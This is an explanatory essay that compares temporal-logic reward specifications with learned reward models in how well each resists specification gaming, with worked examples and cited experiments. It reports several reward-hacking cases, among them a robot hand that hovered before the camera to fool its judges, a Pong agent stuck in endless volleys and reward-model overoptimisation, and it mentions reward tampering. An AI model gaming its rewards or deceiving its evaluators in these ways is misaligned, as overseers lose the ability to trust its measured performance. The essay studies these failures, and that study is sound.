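# Do temporal-logic rewards resist specification gaming better than learned reward models?

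## How a formula and a reward model each turn intent into reward

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020) that a programmer has to write the function that produces the reward, because the agent does not perceive reward in its surroundings.

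Writing a reward function by hand is hard, and researchers have developed two main alternatives. One is to state the task as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and reward behaviour that makes the formula true. The other is to show people samples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and train a neural network to predict their answers. The network's output then serves as the reward. Advocates of temporal logic expect it to leave agents fewer loopholes. A loophole can open at any step between what a designer wants and the reward an agent receives, so checking this requires following each method through every step.

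### Rewards, policies and specification gaming

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition distribution $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards:

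$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 received ten steps later counts for about 0.35. Training searches for an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return. This definition depends on the designer's wishes only through $r$.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and a weaker one might never have found this solution.

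Specification gaming is also commonly called "reward hacking". Amodei, Olah and colleagues used that term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts its spirit. Some later work separates the two terms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that arise in training and studies "specification gaming" in deployed models. The distinction matters little here because the problem starts in training for both reward formulas and reward models.

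### A coffee errand in linear temporal logic

Much of the research on logic-specified rewards uses a toy office environment, a 12-by-9 grid with a coffee machine, an office and some fragile decorations (say, plants). A robot must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without ever stepping on a plant.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes such errands with propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. Here there are three: *coffee* (the robot is at the coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *plant* (it is on a plant). The usual connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) combine them, and four operators add time:

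- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ: φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does hold at some point.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always").

The errand becomes

$$F(\textit{coffee} \wedge F\,\textit{office}) \;\wedge\; G(\neg \textit{plant})$$

The nesting sets the order of events. The robot must be at the coffee machine at some step and reach the office at that step or later. The simpler formula F *coffee* ∧ F *office* would also be true if the robot visited the office first and then went for coffee without delivering it.

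Standard LTL applies to infinite sequences of states. A finite run can prove the "eventually" half of the formula true, as soon as the robot delivers, but it can only prove the "always" half false. Training episodes end, however, and a variant called LTLf evaluates the same operators over finite sequences. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, writes this same errand in LTLf. The formula needs a third clause, under which the robot, once it has the coffee, may be at the office only at the final step. A person asking a colleague for coffee would leave this condition unstated, but without it the agent could collect the reward again by being at the office a second time.

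### The reward machine, state by state

In the errand, the robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the office if it has been to the coffee machine, and 0 if it has not. Its position does not show whether it has been there, so the reward depends on history and lacks the Markov property that an MDP assumes.

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that takes as input the set of propositions true at each step, moves between states, and outputs a reward with each move. The labelling function, a program or sensor, determines which propositions are true. The coffee errand needs four states: $u_0$ (no coffee yet), $u_1$ (has coffee), $u_A$ (delivered) and $u_R$ (stepped on a plant). The last two end the episode.

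| Current state | True at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | *plant* | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | *coffee*, not *plant* | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | neither | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | *plant* | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | *office*, not *plant* | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | neither | $u_1$ | 0 |

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful run. The robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down two squares to the office. The labelling function outputs { }, {*coffee*}, { }, { }, {*office*}. The reward machine starts in $u_0$, stays there on the first empty label, moves to $u_1$ on *coffee*, stays there for the next two empty labels, and moves to $u_A$ on *office*, which gives a reward of 1.

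Now suppose the robot steps onto a plant after fetching the coffee, which produces the trace { }, {*coffee*}, { }, {*plant*}. The machine reaches $u_1$ as before, then moves to $u_R$, and the episode ends with no reward. A robot that wandered without finding the coffee machine would stay in $u_0$ and also earn nothing. The formula is false in both cases, so equal rewards match it correctly, but they give an agent that cannot complete the delivery no reason to avoid the plants.

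To train on this reward, we combine the environment and the machine into a product MDP whose states are pairs $(s,u)$. With 108 squares and two live machine states, there are at most 216 pairs. The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so standard learning algorithms apply unchanged. The policy can act differently on the same square, heading for the coffee machine in $u_0$ and for the office in $u_1$.

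Designers can write a formula instead of drawing the reward machine by hand. Camacho and colleagues translate the formula into a finite automaton and the automaton into a reward machine, and they prove that the machine gives exactly the reward the formula prescribes. In the worst case, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though they note that existing tools work well in practice. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the robot has visited a square.

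A single reward at the end makes learning slow, so Camacho and colleagues add intermediate "shaping" rewards calculated from the machine. These are differences of a potential function, so they don't change the ranking of policies. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee, 1 for breaking one afterwards, and 2 for delivering the coffee. But over a run that finishes, the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total, 0.9, whether the robot delivers or breaks something. Shaping rewards without this structure can change which policy is best, and then the agent is no longer pursuing the task the formula specifies.

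### Signal temporal logic and the robustness degree

Propositions are either true or false, whereas a physical robot has distances and speeds. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with numerical conditions of the form $h(x) \geq 0$, where $x$ is the state, and attaches time bounds to the operators: F with the subscript [0,30] means "within 30 seconds". Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed giving formulas of this kind a many-valued meaning, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, took up the same idea. The result is the robustness degree ρ, a real number that measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Its definition is recursive:

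$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h(x)\geq 0,\,t) &= h(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}
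$$

"Always" joins a condition across time steps with "and", so it takes the minimum value, while "eventually" joins it with "or", so it takes the maximum. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the resulting value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. Conventions differ at zero. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) counts a condition as true when $h$ is exactly 0, while definitions built on strict inequalities do not.

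Put the coffee robot on a real floor. Let *coffee* mean that it is within 1 metre of the coffee machine, *office* that it is within 1 metre of the office, and *plant* that it is within 0.5 metres of a plant. The margin for *coffee* is then 1 minus the distance to the machine, and likewise for *office*. For *plant* it is 0.5 minus the distance, and the "not" flips the sign. Over three steps, with distances in metres:

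| Step | To coffee machine | To office | To plant | ρ(*coffee*) | ρ(*office*) | ρ(¬*plant*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

We evaluate the formula from the inside out, with every operator running to the end of the trajectory. "Eventually *office*" is worth 0.6 from each of the three steps, since the best margin lies at the end. Taking the minimum of that and ρ(*coffee*) at each step gives −2.0, 0.6 and −2.0, and the outer "eventually" takes the largest, 0.6. "Always not *plant*" is the smallest entry in the last column, 0.3. The outer "and" takes the minimum of 0.6 and 0.3, so the robustness degree is 0.3 and the robot has satisfied the formula. If the robot had passed 0.2 metres from the plant at step 1 instead of 0.8, the robustness degree would have been −0.3.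 Stopping closer to the office would not have raised it above 0.3, because the robot's closest approach to the plant determines the value.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used this number directly as the reward for robots, citing reward hacking as a reason. They defined their own logic in which time bounds are optional. They argue that a robot learning to put a beer in the fridge should not fail because somebody guessed the wrong deadline for opening the door. The drawback of their method is that the reward is calculated from a whole trajectory, so the agent receives it only at the end.

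Other researchers derive different rewards from the same kind of formula, because an STL formula does not determine a reward until someone chooses how to convert it. During an episode, the exact robustness degree still depends on the future, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the final value. Jagabathula and colleagues convert the formula into a moving region of space, such that any trajectory staying inside it satisfies the formula, and reward the agent at each step for being near the middle. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build a reward machine with clocks and aim to maximise the satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory produced by the policy satisfies the formula. They do not maximise expected robustness, because a policy can achieve a high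 average through a few very robust trajectories while often violating the formula.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The other method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from the observation that people often find it easier to compare two results than to specify or produce a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun set out the statistics in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), mainly for language models, where a "behaviour" is a response to a prompt. Annotators see two responses and mark the better one. The analyst assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference in scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

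$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose clip A shows the coffee robot walking round a plant and clip B shows it brushing the leaves. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' answers most likely. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(73/27), again about 1. Scores of 102 and 101 fit these answers as well as 2 and 1 do, because comparisons determine only the difference between scores. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Unlike a positive robustness degree, which means that the robot has done the task, a positive score from a reward model means nothing until it is compared with the scores of other behaviour.

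In practice, engineers train one network to score all clips or responses instead of fitting a separate score to each. They usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to maximise the likelihood of all the comparisons together. The network can then score responses that no annotator has seen, which makes it useful but also risky. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A single comparison can't show which of these qualities the score should reward. That takes many varied comparisons, and annotators are inconsistent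 and disagree with one another.

The last stage trains the policy to score well on the fitted model. Since the policy may drift towards responses that the network overrates, designers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \tau \times \text{divergence from the original policy}$$

The designer chooses the weight τ, as with the shaping rewards for the formula. Lowering τ lets the policy move further from where it started to raise its score, but risks overoptimisation, where the score rises while true quality falls.

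### The links at which each reward can fail

Both methods are chains of translation, with four links each.

| Stage | Reward from a formula | Reward from a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing what is wanted | **Intent to formula.** The designer omits or miswrites a requirement. | **Intent to comparisons.** Annotators misjudge, disagree, or cannot see what matters. |
| Connecting it to behaviour | **Formula to propositions.** The labelling function reports something false. | **Comparisons to reward model.** The network misjudges behaviour unlike its training data. |
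| Producing a number | **Formula to numerical reward.** A violating policy outscores a satisfying one. | **Reward model to training reward.** Scaling or penalties change which policy scores best. |
| Training | **Reward to learned policy.** The algorithm settles on a policy short of the best. | **Reward to learned policy.** The same. |

The coffee formula leaves out part of the intent, since it contains nothing about spilling the coffee or bumping into people. A human annotator who watched the robot do either would probably object without having been told to. But annotators can only object to what they see. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) retells the case of a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it believed it had grasped the object.

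The step that links a formula's propositions to the world is easy to overlook because most experiments make it trivial. Li, Klassen and colleagues note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on hand-designed labelling functions based on the simulator, which records the robot's true position. A robot in a real office has to rely on a camera instead. Parac and colleagues treat real-world labelling functions as inherently noisy, and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains a classifier to do the labelling. The formula's reward then depends on a learned component too, although that component is trained to detect something narrow, such as whether the robot is on a plant, rather than to judge whether an outcome is good, as a reward model is. The unambiguous semantics that Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues attribute to formal languages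 in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) determine which sequences of labels satisfy a formula, but not whether the labels are correct.

Failures at the training link are failures of learning, not specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues distinguish wrong objectives, which lead to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from faults in the learning process. An agent that never masters the coffee errand, for example, is incompetent. The training link still matters because proofs about formulas usually concern the optimal policy, which neural network training may not find. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action, converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but that this guarantee disappears once a deep network estimates those values.

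Two other weaknesses lie outside both chains. An agent may exploit a bug in its simulator. Dharna and colleagues class this separately from flawed rewards because the usual remedy is to repair the environment, not the reward. An agent acting in the real world might also interfere with whatever stores or computes its reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. Writing the task in logic doesn't protect against tampering, because a reward machine runs on a computer just as a reward model does.

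## The case that logic-specified rewards are harder to game

Much of the case for temporal logic concerns how a stated task is turned into a numerical reward. Engineers who write that reward by hand can make mistakes that only show up in training. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting policies, which earn the maximal reward but fail the task or behave unsafely.

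*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) attributes this failure to reward functions whose meaning nobody can guarantee, so that a higher expected return need not mean that the agent satisfies the task better. The paper equates this with the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described, but its version is narrower because it covers only mismatches between the reward and the specification, not those between the specification and what the designer wanted. A formula could therefore rule out reward hacking in this sense and still omit much of what the designer wanted.

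### A reward with an exact meaning

A standard example of specification gaming is a robot that gets a reward each time it picks up rubbish. Li and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on temporal-logic rewards for robots, repeat the warning that it may learn to make a mess and then clean it up. The formula F G *clean*, which is true if the office eventually becomes clean and stays clean, removes this incentive. A run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so making and cleaning up another mess adds no reward. The robot might still make a mess if nothing penalizes it, and a designer who wants to prevent that has to add a clause against it.

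For tasks with a deadline, a short proof shows that the reward matches the formula. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), considers a warehouse robot that must reach a target *g* without hitting an obstacle *o*. The task is written as "Eventually *g* ∧ Always ¬*o*". If the robot has a fixed number of steps and the reward is 1 when the run satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. So the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The tutorial shows that for some tasks without a deadline, no discounted reward has this property in every environment.

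A trajectory with a positive robustness degree is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, but a positive total from a hand-written sum of rewards gives no such guarantee. For comparison, Li and colleagues wrote a sum for a robot arm, with a reward of 5 for each step at the goal and −2 for each step inside an obstacle. An arm that cuts through an obstacle for three steps loses 6 points, but it gains 10 if the shortcut gets it to the goal two steps sooner. The robustness degree of that trajectory is negative however long the arm stays at the goal.

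Advocates can also argue that a formula still applies as the policy changes during training. A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the behaviour that annotators compared, but the rules for evaluating a formula cover every trajectory. This advantage shrinks if the labelling function is a trained classifier, which can also fail in unfamiliar states.

### Reading and checking the specification

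Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that reward engineering mixes up specifying what the agent should accomplish with choosing rewards that help it learn. The warehouse formula only specifies the goal. A reviewer can read it and notice, say, that it contains nothing about dropping the box. To find the same omission in a weighted sum, the reviewer has to work out which behaviour would maximise the sum. A reward model is even harder to audit, because its criteria are spread across the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read them directly.

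Readability has limits because people misread formulas, and even a correctly read formula may be too vague. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, calls the approach a principled alternative to designing rewards but concedes that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit its practical use.

A formula can also be used to test a policy after training. A model checker is a program that explores the states a modeled system can reach and either confirms that the system satisfies a formula or produces a run that violates it. In the coffee errand, a model checker could follow every transition possible under the fixed policy in the small product MDP and report any path that leads onto a plant. The result would not depend on the training reward, so the check could catch a policy that had exploited a badly converted formula. A reward model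 provides no comparable test because its scores have no natural zero to separate passing from failing.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial proposal, lists reward hacking among the problems that temporal logic can mitigate. It also mentions the related use of formulas for verification and for shielding, in which a separate component blocks actions that would break a safety rule. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate argue that safety-critical applications need a systematic, formal way of stating requirements.

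However, model checking requires a model of the environment, and reinforcement learning usually assumes that the transition probabilities are unknown. Without a model, engineers can only sample runs and estimate how often the policy satisfies the formula. Like the reward, a model checker uses the formula as written, so it can't detect a requirement that the author forgot.

### Robot arms and a toaster

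In 2016, Li and colleagues made the first prominent claim that temporal-logic rewards address reward hacking. They compared the robustness degree with hand-written rewards, first in simulation and then on a physical robot.

The simulated arm has three joints and moves in a plane. In the first task, its tip must reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it must visit three goals in a set order without returning to any of them, and avoid three obstacles. Each task has a formula and two comparison rewards. The discrete reward gives fixed amounts, such as the 5 and −2 above, and in the second task it deducts 5 for visiting the goals in the wrong order. The continuous reward is a weighted sum of distances that rises as the arm approaches the correct goal and moves away from the obstacles. Its reported result is the best from a grid of weights.

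They trained policies on every reward with the same algorithm, using four random seeds for each. They also tried the hand-written rewards with a version of the algorithm that uses feedback from each step. On the first task, a well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did considerably better than the hand-written rewards, and the arm received the discrete reward so rarely that it learned nothing useful.

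However, the evaluation metric favoured the formula. Because returns from different reward functions are on different scales, the authors scored every policy by its robustness, which only some of the policies had been trained to maximise. The comparison shows that the formula's reward was easier to learn from, at least on the harder task. It can't reveal a trajectory that satisfies the formula but isn't what the designer wanted, because such a trajectory would score well.

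The experiment on the physical robot is better evidence. A Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread into a toaster, learning both where to move its gripper and when to let go. The formula has four requirements:

- never hit the table or the toaster;
- eventually reach the slot;
- keep the gripper closed until then;
- keep it open from the next step onwards.

The formula doesn't mention the bread, and the researchers did not track the bread's position. Their comparison reward combined the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and the error in the gripper's position. They tuned its weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible. In 10 trials of each trained policy, the one trained on the formula succeeded every time. The robot did not learn the task with the comparison reward because it never learned the correct timing for its gripper.

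These trials checked a physical outcome, so they did test whether the formula captured its authors' intent. Four requirements about the gripper were enough to get the bread into the toaster. But there were only ten trials, and a policy that works only 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten. The formula's reward also needed some hand-tuning. Robustness is sensitive to the scale of each margin, so the authors had to normalise the gripper's margin.

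It is also unclear whether the comparison reward was gamed. Gaming requires a high reward, but the authors plotted the robustness of the resulting trajectories, not the reward the robot was trained on. They explain that a large weight on reaching the slot would make the robot give its gripper less priority. The robot may have found a way to collect most of the reward without releasing the bread properly, or it may have failed to learn. The comparison rewards in all these experiments were hand-written, so the results give no evidence about reward models trained on human preferences.

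### What advocates measured in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly made formal rewards more expressive or easier to learn from. The comparisons are still with other formal rewards or hand-written ones, not with learned reward models.

An ordinary reward machine cannot keep an unbounded count, so a designer who needs one may have to settle for an approximation of the task. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build reward machines from a language that can store and compare values, and they say the added precision helps to mitigate misspecification. In their main experiment, an agent on a grid reads a number at square A, visits B and C, and then has to visit D that number of times. It learned the task for every number tested, up to 10. Rival reward machines with counters failed above 3, but Donnelly et al. had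 defined inputs for those machines only up to 3.

This experiment measured learning speed and success, and a separate analysis compared specification sizes. Success meant completing the specified sequence, so the experiment could not have detected gaming. The authors leave tests on the AI Safety Gridworlds to future work. These are small DeepMind environments for studying unsafe behaviour, including reward gaming.

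*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) did use three of those gridworlds among its 12 environments. Its version of LTLf lets a proposition take any value from 0 to 1, so a program called a reward monitor can reward the agent for partial progress at every step. If the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor replaces all later rewards with zero or a fixed penalty. This closes one familiar loophole, in which the agent makes up for a violation by doing well on other goals.

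The paper compares this monitor with a true-or-false version and with a hand-written reward for each environment, scoring all three by a measure of task completion that the agent never saw. The hand-written reward did best in 9 of the 12 environments. In Conveyor Belt, where the agent must stop a vase from falling off a moving belt, it reached 61%, against 29% for the new monitor and 27% for the true-or-false one. The new monitor did best in Sokoban, a gridworld about avoiding irreversible side effects, but it beat the hand-written reward there by only 53% to 50%. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the monitors used only what the agent could observe and some hand-written rewards used more information.

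A hidden completion score could in principle reveal gaming, which would appear as high reward with low completion. But the authors averaged completion over all training episodes, so slow learning also lowers it. They also often built the score from the same quantities as the formula. In Cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole and move to a target position, completion is the mean of balance and progress towards the target. These are the formula's two propositions, so the score would also omit any requirement missing from the formula.

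Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, go further and drop the guarantee that a positive score means success. They object that the exact robustness degree is a minimum, so it doesn't reflect improvement in any part of the task except the worst. They replace it with a smoothed average, minus a penalty for large differences between the parts. With their settings, margins of −0.2, 1 and 1 combine to about 0.44, although the first requirement has failed. They argue that this doesn't matter for a reward, because an agent can learn good behaviour even from a formula that is too strict for it to satisfy.

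They trained six simulated robots to move forward safely and tested each policy on 100 seeds. They measured distance, effort, safety, the average margin by which the policy satisfied the formula, and the environment's standard reward, but not gaming as such. Their reward produced the greatest distance on all six robots. The results for two of them also show how loosely the margin can track movement:

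| Robot | Reward used in training | Distance covered | Average margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Exact robustness | −1.59 | 0.37 | 100 of 100 |
| Swimmer | Singh and Saha's | 7.18 | 0.37 | 99 of 100 |
| Walker | Exact robustness | 8.56 | 0.71 | 99 of 100 |
| Walker | Singh and Saha's | 18.71 | 0.59 | 100 of 100 |

The swimmer trained on exact robustness ended up behind its starting point, yet its average margin equalled that of the swimmer that moved forward. Singh and Saha explain that the margin usually depends on the safety requirements, so moving faster does little to raise it. The formula may also have contributed, because it requires a forward speed above 0.1 only at some moment within 15 time steps, which a robot could achieve by lurching forward and then sliding back. Singh and Saha treat the result as a failure to produce a useful controller, but a good score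 for a swimmer that drifts backwards comes close to specification gaming.

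## The case for learned reward models, and how they are gamed

The case for learned reward models is that people can judge behaviour more easily than they can specify it. Anyone who watched that swimmer drift backwards would have known something was wrong, even without knowing what speed the formula should have required. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, whereas most people can look at two pans and pick the better one.

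Temporal logic doesn't remove this difficulty. A designer can easily write F *scrambled*, but someone still has to build a detector for *scrambled*, and for an egg that would probably be a network trained on human judgements. Logic helps most with tasks that are hard because of the order and timing of events, and much less when a good result is hard to recognise.

### What people can judge but not write down

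The problem comes up constantly with language models. Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to specify as a single correct response.

Developers have largely moved away from reward models where a program can check the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) explains that training for mathematics and code now usually relies on answer checks and unit tests, which allow much longer optimisation. No such test exists for counselling or short stories. One alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each response, but it rewards only what its writers thought to include. The coffee formula, which left out spilling, had the same weakness. A reward model can pick up a quality that nobody listed if that quality influenced the annotators'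 choices.

Baldo and colleagues also cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate responses with a shared rubric. This gives reward models only limited support, because psychiatrists who disagree about ratings may also disagree about comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their absolute scores, but their annotators judged short clips of simulated robots and video games, not counselling.

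### Teaching a backflip with 900 comparisons

The 2017 system ran three processes at once. An agent acted in a simulator and trained on the reward model's current output. The system showed a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. It kept refitting the reward model to all the answers so far. To save the person's time, it trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which they disagreed most, although this made results worse on some tasks.

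Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but never beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

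They then tested the method on behaviour that had no existing score. After they answered 900 queries in less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They wrote that it was unclear how anyone could design a reward for such behaviour by hand.

People can in fact hand-code a reward for a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used one as a baseline, and its version of preference learning achieved a single backflip with only 350 labels. An engineer could probably also write the task in signal temporal logic, as a full backward rotation followed by an upright landing. The backflip therefore shows that comparisons can be quick and need no programming, but the egg and the counselling session are better examples of tasks that are hard to specify.

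### Why the comparisons have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, a simple tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them. It kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

For this test, the researchers computed the comparisons from the game's real score, so every comparison was correct and annotator error did not cause the failure. The reward model failed because the clips showed early play. It had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent's later play led to situations where the missing part mattered.

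New comparisons can repair this kind of error. If an annotator sees an endless volley beside a clip of a winning shot and chooses the shot, the next refit should lower the volley's score. The annotator doesn't need to diagnose the problem or know how the reward model works. Repairing a formula takes more expertise, since someone has to notice that the swimmer is sliding backwards, work out which clause allows it and write a better one. But the designer can see exactly what a new clause changes, while refitting a network may also change its scores for behaviour that nobody compared.

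### How training finds what the model overrates

A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus some error. Training turns that error into gaming in stages.

1. The policy produces many responses, and the reward model overrates some of them.
2. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether the score came from quality or from error. The responses that it reinforces therefore have more positive error than average.
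3. The policy's behaviour shifts towards those responses and away from anything that the annotators compared.
4. In this unfamiliar territory the errors get larger, and the next round of training has bigger ones to find.

The second stage alone would slow the improvement in quality but not reverse it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If they have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality, so quality still rises with the score, but at half the rate.

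Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality breaks down, which can happen in the later stages. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where extra length helps.

### The rise and fall of true quality

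Measuring this with human annotators would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

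They did this in two ways: with ordinary reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n*, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Here are some of the responses best-of-*n* selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses sampled | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
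| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but with a hundred, the search found a wrong answer that the small model rated far higher. The gold model is also flawed, since it scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge.

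Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy's distribution of responses has not changed and grows as the two distributions separate. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, follows

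$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. The best-of-*n* formula, chosen based on results for up to 1,000 samples, then predicted results for up to 60,000.

Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks where the slope of the curve, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, is zero, which happens at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are illustrative values and not fitted ones, the peak is at $d = e$, or about 2.72.

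| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

By $d = 8$ the policy is worse than before training. But Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's own score kept growing roughly in proportion to $d$, so a team that watched only this score would think the policy was still improving.

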